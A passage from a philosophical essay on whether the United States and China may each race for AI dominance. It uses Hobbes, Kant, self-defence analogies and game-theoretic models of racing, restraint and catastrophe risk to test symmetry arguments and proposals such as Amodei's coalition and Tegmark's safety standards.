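The old case of the plank shows how two people can each be permitted to pursue something only one of them can have. Two shipwrecked men swim toward a plank that will sink if both cling to it. In *Two Men on a Plank*, Claire Finkelstein (2001) asks whether both can have a right to it, and whether each may save himself by pushing the other off. The swim is the easier part of the case. Each man may swim for the plank, because neither has a duty to hang back and drown. But neither has a claim to it, so the slower man cannot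 accuse the faster one of taking what was his. These permissions conflict in the sense that only one man can get the plank, but neither wrongs the other by trying.

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that without government everyone would have the right of nature, which he defined as each man's liberty to use his own power to preserve himself. Panichas discusses this definition in *Hobbes, Prudence, and Basic Rights*. Some of Hobbes's readers think that a right of everyone to everything is self-refuting. Eggers argues in *Hobbes, Kant and the universal right to all things* that it is not, because a mere liberty can consistently belong to everyone at once. Hobbes did not think this consistency would bring peace, because he believed that two men who want the same thing and cannot both enjoy it become enemies.

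A claim, unlike a permission, places a duty on someone else. A post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians discusses an essay by the political philosopher Hillel Steiner, who holds that genuine rights can never conflict. On this view, rights work like rights of way at a crossroads, where a rule that gave each of two drivers priority over the other would be no rule at all. If the United States had a claim to lead in AI, China would have a duty to let it lead. By premise 2, China would then have the same claim, and the United States would have a duty to let China lead. The two duties cannot both hold. So if the two nations are relevantly similar, neither has a claim to the lead. The United States may try to stay ahead, but China has no duty to let it.

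Beijing has the same problem. If the United States may seek an advantage and China has no claim on American chips, the United States does not violate a duty by refusing to sell them merely because the refusal leaves China behind. Chen's complaint that certain countries block others from advanced technology therefore needs another basis, such as a trade rule both sides have accepted.

Pushing a man off the plank is much harder to defend than reaching it before him. A sailor holding the plank was safe until someone attacked him, and many people would say he has a claim not to be attacked. A government that trains more engineers than its rival is like the sailor who swims faster, while one that sabotages its rival's data centers is like the sailor who pushes. Both nations could be permitted to sabotage each other only if neither had a claim against sabotage, and that would return them to the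 condition without government that Hobbes described.

The plank comparison is also generous to the rival nations. The sailors may fight over the plank because each will otherwise drown. A nation that could be safe at parity is more like a sailor who already has a life jacket, and he has far less excuse for fighting. The two permissions are consistent, but that does not improve the outcome, since both men drown if both cling to the plank.

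### Dominance as a policy for every nation

Dominance, like any lead, is a positional good, so two rivals cannot both have it. But every country can try for it, just as every team in a league can try for the title within rules they all accept.

The best-known test for policies that not everyone can carry through comes from Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that a person should act only on a maxim that he could at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is roughly a policy, covering what someone does and why. Kant thought a maxim could fail this test in two ways. If everyone borrowed money on promises they didn't mean to keep, nobody would believe such promises, and the borrower's plan could not work. A world where nobody helps anyone is possible, but Kant thought that even a prosperous man could not will it, since he might one day need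 help himself.

The first use does not condemn seeking dominance merely because not every nation can dominate. The same reasoning would wrongly condemn running for mayor or applying for a job with a single vacancy. A policy covers what someone tries to do, and a world in which every nation tries to dominate is possible. The plan need not fail in such a world either. The false promise works only because other people are honest, whereas a nation may come out ahead even though all the others are trying to.

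One way of seeking dominance fails Kant's test. Suppose two governments sign an agreement to test their AI systems thoroughly, and one secretly skips the tests to get ahead while the other complies. Its plan depends on the other's restraint, just as a false promise depends on other people's honesty. If every signatory did the same, there would be no restraint to exploit. We can reach this conclusion without settling what dominance would be like.

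The second use of the test concerns dominance itself. To will the policy as a law, Ruth must accept a world in which any nation that can gain power over the others does so. She cannot assume that her own nation will be the strong one, just as the prosperous man cannot assume that he will always be prosperous. The loser of a chess match can play again the next day, but a dominated nation may no longer be able to pursue its own aims, including caring for its citizens, which was why it wanted power in the first place. Ruth cannot consistently want to protect America's power to look after Americans and also will a law that would let whichever nation wins take that power away.

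So Kant's test allows a nation to try to lead, even though only one nation can succeed. It rules out pursuing dominance over other nations because of what success would do to the losers. An American can will that every country should try for the dominance the White House wants if that dominance is only commercial, but not if it means being able to dictate to China.

Someone who enjoys danger might say he would accept the gamble. Hospers's egoist, for example, enjoyed life as a cutthroat game. But a government that takes that gamble risks the independence of citizens who may not share its taste for danger. Kant also did not mean the test to depend on tastes. Anyone with aims has reason to keep the ability to pursue them.

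A defensive policy is harder to judge. A government might seek dominance only because it fears that a rival will otherwise dominate it, and most people could will that every nation protect itself from subjection. If parity would protect it well enough, the government should settle for parity. If only dominance would be enough, the answer depends on what would happen if every nation reasoned this way. If that made it more likely that some nation would end up dominant, the policy would defeat its own purpose for every nation but the winner and fail the test. If the rivals instead held one another in check, the policy would pass, though no nation would gain the dominance it sought.

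## Differences said to break the symmetry

A difference between the United States and China breaks the symmetry only if it affects what a nation may do and applies to only one of them. Defenders of an American lead have proposed several such differences. The simplest test of each is whether a Chinese official could truthfully make the same claim about China.

### "We race only because they do"

Many people who dislike the race defend it as self-protection for the United States. They say they would gladly slow down, but China is hurrying and it would be too dangerous to let it get ahead. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that if China led, "nothing else would matter."

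Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If he is right, no responsible government would let itself fall that far behind. But China is the country that is behind, so his comparison gives Beijing a stronger reason to hurry than it gives Washington. After Anthropic released Mythos to selected partners in April, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. The remark appears in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that urges the United States to extend its lead.

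Political scientists call this a security dilemma. Each side takes steps to protect itself, the other can't tell those steps from preparations to attack, and both end up less safe. Each can also say that the other started it. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its big chip programs years before the American export controls. Beijing can reply that the controls proved it was unwise to depend on American chips.

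Even a proposal to slow down can look hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called Amodei's September plan an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony."

In the ethics of self-defense, the symmetry fails when one party is an aggressor, because the two then have different permissions. If a robber attacks a shopkeeper, the shopkeeper may hit him with a broom because the robber is threatening him wrongfully, but the robber may not hit back and call that self-defense.

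Suppose two brothers come home separately to a dark house. Each hears the other, takes him for a burglar and picks up a poker. Neither has attacked anyone, so neither has lost his right not to be attacked. Philosophers disagree about whether the brothers would be justified in swinging. Some think only the facts can justify harming someone, so neither brother is justified, though both should be excused. Others think a reasonable fear is enough, so both are justified. On either view the brothers are in the same position. Two parties can both be justified defenders only if reasonable fear is enough, and then the justification cannot favor either one.

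As far as racing goes, the United States and China are like the brothers. Neither wrongs the other merely by trying to get ahead, just as neither swimmer wrongs the other by heading for the plank. Sabotage would be aggression, and if China attacked American data centers, the United States would gain a permission to defend itself that China lacked. Anthropic accuses the Chinese government of hacking and Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If these accusations are true, they may justify countermeasures such as tighter security. They don't justify skipping safety tests, because developing models faster doesn't prevent hacking or distillation.

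There are limits to the danger that even a genuine defender may impose on bystanders. A shopkeeper may not throw a firebomb into a crowded shop to stop a robber, and the United States may not expose Uruguay to unlimited danger to defend itself.

A nation that says it races "only because they do" should be ready to stop if its rival verifiably stopped, and that readiness is a test of its sincerity. Amodei comes fairly close to passing this test, because he wants democracies to seek limits together with China where compliance can be verified. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" fails it, because that would be a reason to race even if China stopped. If one government offered limits that inspectors could check and the other refused, the first would have a much better claim to be defending itself.

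Until that happens, the defensive argument does not break the symmetry. The argument also changes if the threat is supposed to come from China's form of government and not from its actions. China can remove a threat that comes from its speed by slowing down, but to remove this one it would have to change how it is governed. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser objected that Amodei could hardly expect China to negotiate after calling it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger".

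### The leader and the follower

American companies are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. He thought the lead would be closer to 18 months if Chinese companies did not distill American models. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarizes Amodei's view that such a lead lets democracies slow down, but only by as much as they are ahead.

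With a lead of nine months, American companies could spend six months on safety and still be three months ahead. If Chinese companies spent the same six months, they would fall from nine months behind to fifteen. If a one-year lead were enough for dominance, the Chinese pause would let America dominate China, while the American pause would not give China the same power over America.

This difference partly breaks the symmetry, but in the follower's favor. The leader has less excuse for haste, just as a rich man has less excuse for stealing bread. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the safety rules people actually propose would set the United States back by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. The estimate is rough, but if it is close, the United States has room to be much more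 careful. The extra duty to be careful belongs to whoever is ahead, so it would pass to China if China took the lead. This is consistent with Premise 2, which only requires us to judge every leader by the same standard.

Trump draws the opposite conclusion from the American lead, since he wants to keep it. But if the leader is justified in hurrying to keep its lead, and the follower is justified in hurrying because it would otherwise never catch up, then both have an excuse to hurry. Some formal models predict that a leader will pause while the follower sprints, but that doesn't establish what either is morally permitted to do.

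Anthropic's better argument for a large lead is that it would make everyone more careful. When two companies are close competitors, each feels pressure to release its next model without proper tests, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A company with a large lead could pause to fix problems. Anthropic thinks that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months and that safety talks with China would go best from that position.

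This argument applies equally to any leader. If a wide gap relieves the pressure, a two-year Chinese lead would relieve it just as well as an American one, so Anthropic needs a separate reason why the leader should be American.

A lead that makes one country feel safe enough to slow down may also make its rival feel desperate. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if they thought American companies were close to AGI. He writes that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to China. Nobody knows whether Beijing would react like this.

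The New Indian Express sees a tension in asking the United States to both slow down and widen its lead. Amodei can answer that a country can do both by withholding chips. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei, the main Chinese chipmaker, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as its American rival Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Refusing to sell chips breaks no duty to China and doesn't require American companies to skip any tests. This is probably the most defensible way to stay ahead. But the case for it depends entirely on the leader using its lead for safety, and nothing currently obliges it to do so.

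### The better government

Anthropic also argues that democracies would use the lead better. Dictators have always needed many people to watch, censor and arrest everyone else, which has limited how much they could repress. AI might do much of that work, so a government could repress its people more thoroughly and perhaps permanently. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and collect biometric data on a huge scale. A democratic government might also misuse AI, but its voters can remove it and its courts can overrule it.

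Like Carl's appeal to freedom, this argument is agent-neutral, so it doesn't depend on a permission to favor one's own country. But it requires counting harm to Chinese and Uruguayan people in full.

This argument would also count against the United States if the American government used AI to control its own citizens. Amodei takes this possibility seriously and wants to ban the police from using fully autonomous weapons. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he thinks democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

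Having the best technology may not be enough to spread a country's values, a problem Drexel (2026) considers in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*. Drexel, of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American research group, notes that American engineers built the internet to resist central control, and that China used it for censorship and surveillance, with help from American companies. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Drexel wants the United States to win the contest over values, but he thinks it needs to decide what democratic AI should look like, and that American AI may now be eroding American values.

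Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built a system like Mythos first, the Chinese government would have been the first to use it to find flaws in American infrastructure. This argument doesn't depend on spreading values. Being first can matter a great deal even if the lead lasts only a few months.

A Chinese official could sincerely make the same claim for China. He might say that the United States uses its technology to punish countries that disobey it, while China offers cheap AI and training to poor ones. He might add that a state that watches its companies closely can stop a dangerous project sooner. Weber and Durkheim each claimed, presumably sincerely, that his own country was fighting for civilization.

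One side of a sincere disagreement can be wrong. Two doctors may recommend different drugs for the same patient, and one drug may still be much better. If a democratic lead would be better for everyone, the two countries differ in a way that matters, and the Chinese official is mistaken.

But the two governments have to act before anyone settles the question. If a nation may seek the lead only when its lead would be best for everyone, at most one of them qualifies, whereas if sincerely believing this is enough, both qualify and the race between them is permitted. The first rule is the right one, but a government can only apply it by using its own judgment, and people are poor judges of their own merits. When nearly everyone in each country concludes that their own country deserves to lead, birthplace explains much of that belief in at least one of the countries.

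One difference does not depend on trusting either government. Americans can publicly deny that their country deserves the lead in AI, and many do, while Chinese citizens who do the same about China run serious risks. A belief that has survived open criticism is better supported than one that citizens may not question. This doesn't prove that an American lead would be better, but it gives an outsider some reason to take the American claim more seriously.

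The argument that one country has a better government only partly breaks the symmetry. It may show that a lead by that country would be better than a lead by its rival, but it doesn't show that the country is justified in racing for the lead, because anyone making an agent-neutral argument also has to count the danger that the race creates for everyone.

### The promise to share

A lead would be easier to accept if the leader promised to share what it gained. Amodei proposed something like this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in AI, even if only temporarily, by scaling quickly and denying chips to its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority (the "stick") and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support (the "carrot"). Eventually, even its worst adversaries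 would find it better to stop competing and accept the benefits.

The promise addresses a real complaint. Medicines and cheap energy are not positional goods, so China could have as much of them as the United States. But Amodei did not offer to share military superiority, which is a positional good and cannot be shared. China would receive the medicines while living under the threat of that superiority. The offer might also come with a political condition. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, an article that supports the proposal, suggests that autocracies might lift their censorship in return for the benefits. A reader who values free speech may welcome that, but the Chinese Communist Party would see it as a demand to give up power.

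The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the proposal the same month in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argues that if the West tries to get ahead in this way, China virtually certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls the result a "suicide race". The winner of an ordinary arms race is better off than the loser, but Tegmark thinks both sides lose massively if either one finishes this race, because we are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, there will be no benefits to share.

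One reader replied that the real disagreement is over whether losing control of AI is more likely, and more dangerous, than permanent dictatorship. Suppose, for illustration, that if the democracies hold back, there is a 5 percent chance that people lose control of AI, and otherwise an even chance that a dictatorship takes the lead. If the democracies scale quickly, the chance of losing control rises to 15 percent, but the chance of a dictatorship taking the lead in the remaining cases falls to 20 percent. Overall, scaling quickly adds 10 points to the chance of losing control and cuts the chance of a dictatorship's lead by about 30 points, from 47.5 percent to 17, so it is worthwhile only if such a lead would be at least about a third as bad as losing control.

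If haste instead raises the chance of losing control to 60 percent, it adds 55 points to that risk and removes about 40 from the risk of a dictatorship taking the lead. Haste is then worthwhile only if a dictatorship's lead would be considerably worse than losing control. Tegmark's view of the danger is closer to this second case. Neither calculation gives extra weight to Americans.

Tegmark's alternative treats the two countries alike. Each would adopt national safety standards out of self-interest, as it already does for drugs and aircraft, and allow any AI tools that met them. Companies could not build AGI until they could show, with numbers, that they could control it. The plan is weak because it needs each government to be as worried about AGI as he is. A government that thought control was fairly easy would see no reason to wait, and its rival would again be under pressure not to wait.

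Amodei changed the proposal in 2026. His June essay still calls for a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to others, but scaling quickly is not among its six goals. The members would coordinate their safety rules, defend one another and reject the use of AI for repression. Other countries that met these standards could join and keep authority over their own affairs, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. Otherwise, the coalition would try to contain and outcompete the regimes that remained repressive. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slowing AI development itself.

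These changes answer part of Tegmark's criticism but don't settle whether anyone should believe the promise. Any nation can promise to share, and Xi has already offered some training places to developing countries. A promise could set one nation apart only if it were much more credible than its rival's. To make it so, the nation would have to give something up before its lead was secure, for example by admitting foreign inspectors to its laboratories. Amodei runs a company, so he cannot bind the United States, and the president, who can, has rejected international regulation of AI. A promise to share could partly break the symmetry, but neither government has yet made one that would.

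### What the rest of the world has accepted

If most countries had freely chosen to follow the United States, that would be a real difference between it and China, just as bathers who elect a lifeguard give her an authority that a stronger swimmer doesn't have.

The rest of the world has had no such choice. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States holds about 75 percent of the world's computing power for AI, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. Many "middle powers" want a say in the standards but don't have the computing power to build rival systems. Countries depend on American or Chinese AI because they have few other options, so their use of it doesn't show that they approve of the country supplying it.

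Amodei's coalition could rest partly on consent, since countries would choose whether to join. But he wants to make staying outside less and less attractive. A government that joined mainly to avoid losing its chips would have had little choice, so its joining would be weak evidence that it thought the terms fair.

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Jordan Ryan (2026) points out that Amodei's essay mentions the developing world only once, as a recipient of benefits. Yet a country with weak hospitals may be among the most exposed to a biological weapon designed with AI. Ryan thinks people who must follow rules should have some part in writing them. He prefers the model of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and its inspectors, which included rivals as well as friends. He admits that inspection is hard and that talks on inspecting for biological weapons collapsed in 2001 when the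 United States walked away, but he takes this as a reason to start early.

Tegmark's plan has the same defect, because it would not rest on consent. He expects the United States and China, once they have adopted their standards, to cooperate in "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world" into doing the same. That may still be wise, since a dangerous system built in a third country could harm everyone.

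Consent does not currently break the symmetry, because neither nation has it. It could if the countries outside the rivalry had a real chance to refuse and chose one leader anyway. Even then, their consent would cover only what they were asked about. Japan, for example, might accept that American AI should be the best and still object if American companies skipped safety tests to stay ahead.

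## How two permitted policies add up to a race

The third premise of the symmetry argument is that if the United States and China both act on the permission to favor themselves, both do worse by their own aims. The permission alone doesn't guarantee this, since two families on the same street can favor their own children for twenty years without harming each other. Whether two nations that favor themselves in AI will race, and regret it, depends on what each would gain and lose by hurrying. Researchers usually work this out with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

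In the simplest model, two nations each choose to race or hold back, which gives four possible outcomes. Each nation has a payoff for each outcome, a number that measures how good the outcome is by that nation's own aims. An outcome is stable if neither nation could do better by changing only its own choice.

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each nation does better by racing whatever the other does, so a joint race is the only stable outcome, even though both prefer joint restraint. Two village shops may face the same problem over Sunday opening. Each gains customers by opening, whether or not the other does, but when both open, they share the same customers and lose their day off.

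In a *trust dilemma*, each side does best by matching the other, whether in restraint or in racing. People at a concert would rather everyone sat, and nobody wants to be the only one standing, but once the front rows stand, those behind have to stand too. Joint restraint and a joint race are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

### Racing for the nation's own benefit

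People who want the United States to race usually assume that it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with payoffs that represent these advocates' assumption. If both nations hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing therefore gives a nation 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races.

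The two philosophers then argue that a joint race is worse than its advocates suppose, partly because it leaves too little time for safety research. If racing doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next replaced it. The philosophers also fear that AI able to locate an enemy's nuclear submarines would weaken deterrence, and that hurried rivals would have less time to negotiate. So they cut the payoff of a joint race from 2 to 1. A selfish nation is still in a prisoner's dilemma, because if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

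Next they question how much a nation gains by racing alone. A narrow lead may not bring dominance, and rivals can steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centers. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as the payoff for joint restraint. A selfish nation then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, though it still does better to race if its rival races.

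### Giving foreigners some weight

These payoffs measure each nation's own interest, so a government that maximized its payoff would give foreigners no weight, whereas most defenders of national partiality would give them some weight, but less than citizens. Suppose each payoff is the welfare of that nation's citizens, and a government gives a citizen's welfare a weight of 1 and a foreigner's a weight of *w*. Then *w* is 0 for a wholly selfish government, 1 for an impartial one, and 1/3 for one that values one citizen's welfare as much as that of three foreigners.

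Under the advocates' payoffs, if China holds back, the United States raises its own payoff from 3 to 4 by racing and lowers China's from 3 to 0. Americans gain 1 and the Chinese lose 3, so racing is worthwhile only if 3*w* is less than 1, or *w* is below 1/3. If China races, the United States raises its own payoff from 0 to 2 by racing too and lowers China's from 4 to 2. Americans gain 2 and the Chinese lose 2, so racing is worthwhile for any *w* below 1.

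Two governments with a *w* below 1/3 are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, and two with a *w* between 1/3 and 1 are in a trust dilemma. The same arithmetic gives these results for all three sets of payoffs, leaving out the ties at the exact boundaries:

| Payoffs | Racing is best whatever the rival does | Trust dilemma | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' payoffs | *w* below 1/3 | *w* between 1/3 and 1 | never |
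| Riskier race | *w* below 1/3 | never | *w* above 1/3 |
| Smaller prize | never | *w* between 0 and 1/2 | *w* above 1/2 |

A government can be fairly partial and still hold back. Under all three sets of payoffs, a government that values one citizen as much as two foreigners has no reason to race against a rival that holds back. But even slight partiality can sustain a race that has already started. With the advocates' payoffs, a nearly impartial government with a *w* of 0.9 will still race if it expects its rival to race, since racing is then worth 3.8 to it and holding back only 3.6.

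In the riskier race, an American government with a *w* of 1/2 will hold back if China races, because racing would bring Americans 1 instead of 0 but leave the Chinese with 1 instead of 4. Americans could reasonably complain that their government, which owes them protection, had sacrificed them to a rival that showed them no such concern.

When the United States races, China loses partly because it falls behind and partly because it faces a greater danger. A nation may discount the first loss but, as with the hurried laboratory, it may discount the second only slightly, if at all. Payoffs that combine the two losses in one number don't allow separate discounts, so a single weight is too crude to settle the complaint.

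Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the thresholds of 1/3 and 1/2 are illustrations. If the advocates' payoff for racing alone were 5 instead of 4, the ranking would be the same, but racing would be best for any *w* up to 2/3. The direction of the effect is more secure, because giving the rival's people more weight makes racing less attractive as long as racing leaves them worse off.

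### Wanting to be ahead

A government can also count a rival's loss as a gain. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models each state as maximizing its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. In this model, a state that pauses for safety while its rival continues always loses ground. Both states therefore cut safety to the minimum they can get away with, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma.

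The conclusion follows quickly because the model leaves the possibility of catastrophe out of what the states are trying to maximize. The paper omits it on the grounds that the danger of being overtaken is immediate, while the danger from badly controlled AI lies in the future. Some officials may well think this way, but a model that assumes this view cannot show that a rational government must race.

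In terms of the weights above, this kind of rivalry means that *w* is below 0. With the smaller prize, any negative weight makes racing best whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give payoffs in which the benefits of cooperation raise joint restraint from 3 to 5. With those payoffs, two selfish nations are in a trust dilemma, and racing is best whatever the rival does only if *w* is below −2/5. Below that weight, Washington values a loss of 5 to the Chinese more than a gain of 2 to Americans.

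None of the grounds for national partiality justifies giving a rival's interests negative weight. A father who favors his daughter doesn't hope that the girl next door fails her exams. Even a government's duty to protect its citizens gives it no reason to want a harmless rival to do badly.

Extreme rivalry also makes premise 3 false. If *w* is −1, the government cares only about the gap between the two nations. Joint restraint and a joint race both leave that gap at zero, so racing leaves neither nation worse off by its own aims, however many people it harms. Racing can be self-defeating for the two nations only if they want something besides being ahead, such as safety or prosperity.

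### Adding the risk of catastrophe

Most of the recent models differ from a simple arms race because they include a disaster that would strike both sides. The most explicit is in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The paper argues that a selfish state might rationally agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. Dung is a co-author, and two other co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

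In their model, each of two states either races or pauses, and one of them eventually wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *W* to the loser, where *W* is the winner's advantage. When *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing. If control of the technology is lost, each state loses *C*, so *C* measures how bad a catastrophe is relative to the value of a safe win.

Three further variables determine how likely each outcome is. The capability gap is how far one state is ahead. The safety level, *s*, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so a racing winner loses control 15 percent of the time. Finally, σ (sigma) is uncertainty about the technology. The larger it is, the less a lead or a sprint determines who wins.

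In this model, to "pause" means to develop AI carefully rather than hastily. If both states pause, one of them still wins, but safely. The model therefore fits an agreement on safety standards better than it fits a ban.

If two equal states both pause, each wins half the time. If only one races, its chance of winning rises by an amount that depends on *B*, which is (1 − *s*) divided by σ. If σ is 0.2, *B* is 0.75, and the racing state wins about 68 percent of the time.

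Roussel and colleagues derive two thresholds for *C*. Above the lower one, a state does better to pause if its rival pauses:

*C* = *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1

Above the upper one, it does better to pause even if its rival races:

*C* = *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (e^*B* − 1) × *L* − 1

Here e is about 2.718 and *L* is the chance that the state would lose if both made the same choice, which is 1/2 for equal states. With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.2, the lower threshold is about 0.76 and the upper one about 2.16. When *C* is at the lower threshold, a state that races alone has a 68 percent chance of winning, and each win is worth 0.85 minus 15 percent of 0.76, or about 0.74. Its expected payoff is therefore about 0.5, the same as if both states paused.

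Below 0.76, only a race is stable, and the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between the thresholds they are in a trust dilemma. Above 2.16, only a joint pause is stable. The next table repeats the calculation for equal states under different assumptions:

| Assumptions | Only a race is stable | Trust dilemma | Only a pause is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | *C* below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | above 2.16 |
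| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | *C* below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | above 8.86 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | *C* below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | above 5.91 |

When σ falls to 0.1, a state that races alone wins 82 percent of the time, so cutting corners is much more tempting. Pausing alone also reduces the risk of catastrophe by less. The risk is 15 percent if both states race. If one pauses, it falls to about 10 percent with the larger σ, because the careful state sometimes wins, but only to about 12 percent with the smaller σ. A state would have to fear catastrophe a great deal to give up its chance of winning for that reduction. Lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers both thresholds, so a credible promise to share the gains would make restraint easier for a selfish rival.

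*C* is easiest to interpret when the winner takes everything. Defeat is then worth 0, so a *C* of 0 means that losing control of AI would be no worse than losing the race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a government that reasons this way. It is about to develop superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control if it goes ahead. If it stops, it estimates a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead, leading to either loss of control or Chinese military superiority, two outcomes it considers equally bad. It goes ahead because it prefers a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome to a 20 percent chance.

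If the whole 20 percent were Chinese superiority, and the government thought this less than half as bad as losing control, it would stop. The physicist Arthur Compton was at the other extreme, and his *C* would have been enormous. During the Second World War, some scientists feared that the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere, and Compton said that slavery under the Nazis would be better than a chance of ending mankind.

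The 15 percent risk is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues take from surveys, including one of over 2,700 researchers in which somewhere between 38 and 51 percent gave very bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. These surveys collect informed guesses and do not measure the risk. With a lower risk of 5 percent and σ at 0.2, the thresholds become 1.21 and 1.70. Selfish states then need to fear catastrophe more before a pause is stable, because each hurried win is safer.

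A more questionable assumption is that the same number sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it, since either could easily change without the other. If skipping safety work kept the 15 percent risk but reduced *B* to 0.1, a state that raced alone would win only about 52 percent of the time. It would then do better to pause whatever its rival did, even if it thought catastrophe no worse than defeat. Astral Codex Ten's low estimate of what safety rules would cost the United States, if roughly right, would support a lower value of *B*.

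In this model, a joint race is worse for both states than a joint pause, whatever the other numbers are. When both race, each is as likely to win as if both had paused, but there is now a danger of catastrophe. So if the two states race, premise 3 is true of them. It is still unclear whether selfish states would race at all.

### A leader and a follower

The results change when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 80 percent of the time if both states made the same choice, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.2. The leader will pause even against a racing rival if *C* is above about 0.27. The follower will race even against a pausing leader if *C* is below about 1.81.

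Between those figures, the leader pauses and the follower races. If *C* is 1, racing raises the follower's chance of winning from 20 to about 35 percent and its expected payoff from 0.20 to about 0.24, while the leader's expected payoff falls from 0.80 to about 0.60. Only the leader is worse off than under a joint pause, so premise 3 is false in this case.

Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. Their other three are Preemption, in which only a race is stable; Trust; and Safe Harmony, in which both states pause. At the same *C* of 1, two equal states would be in Trust and might well agree to pause. A lead can therefore make an agreement harder, because the follower has less to lose from breaking it. In the example, the follower joins the pause only once it thinks a catastrophe would be nearly twice as bad as a safe victory would be good.

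These models descend from one that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, in which teams competing to build AI choose how much safety to give up. According to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), the danger depended on the teams' capabilities, the enmity between them and what they knew about each other. Knowing a great deal about a rival's progress could increase the danger. Roussel and colleagues say that Preemption and Safe Harmony agree with the 2016 findings. Their model produces the other two outcomes because it gives states only two choices and allows catastrophe to be worse than defeat.

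### What one nation's caution can achieve

The models differ mainly on whether a nation makes itself any safer by holding back while its rival races. Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, assume that it doesn't. In their model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. That country gets *A* and the other gets a smaller amount *B* (not the *B* used above). If one country hurries and the other doesn't, the careful one develops AGI with a probability *x* of less than one half. If either country hurries, both lose an amount *c* because of the added danger.

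A country that hurries while its rival is careful gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. Suppose coming first is worth 100 (*A*), coming second is worth 40 (*B*), and a careful country would beat a hurried one 30 percent of the time (*x* = 0.3). Hurrying alone gains 0.2 × 60, or 12. If *c* is less than 12, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is more than 12, joint caution is stable, and each country only needs confidence that the other will be careful.

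In the RAND model, a selfish country whose rival is certain to race always does better to race too, however great the danger, because both will bear *c* anyway. Selfish restraint is therefore more fragile than in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where a careful state may win and so prevent the catastrophe.

If each government gave foreigners a weight of 1/3, joint caution would become stable when *c* exceeded 6 instead of 12. A country that hurries gains a prize the other loses and puts both in danger, so even a modest concern for foreigners makes hurrying much less attractive. An impartial government would never hurry first, because the other country's loss would cancel its gain.

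*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, considers a real halt, in which nobody builds superintelligence and each side gets 0. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth −4 and catastrophe is worth −90. If the chance of catastrophe is above 10 percent, building alone is worse than not building, and the two sides are in a trust dilemma. Between about 3 and 10 percent, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Below about 3 percent, both do better in a joint race than in a joint halt, because the average of winning and losing is 3, which outweighs the small risk of catastrophe.

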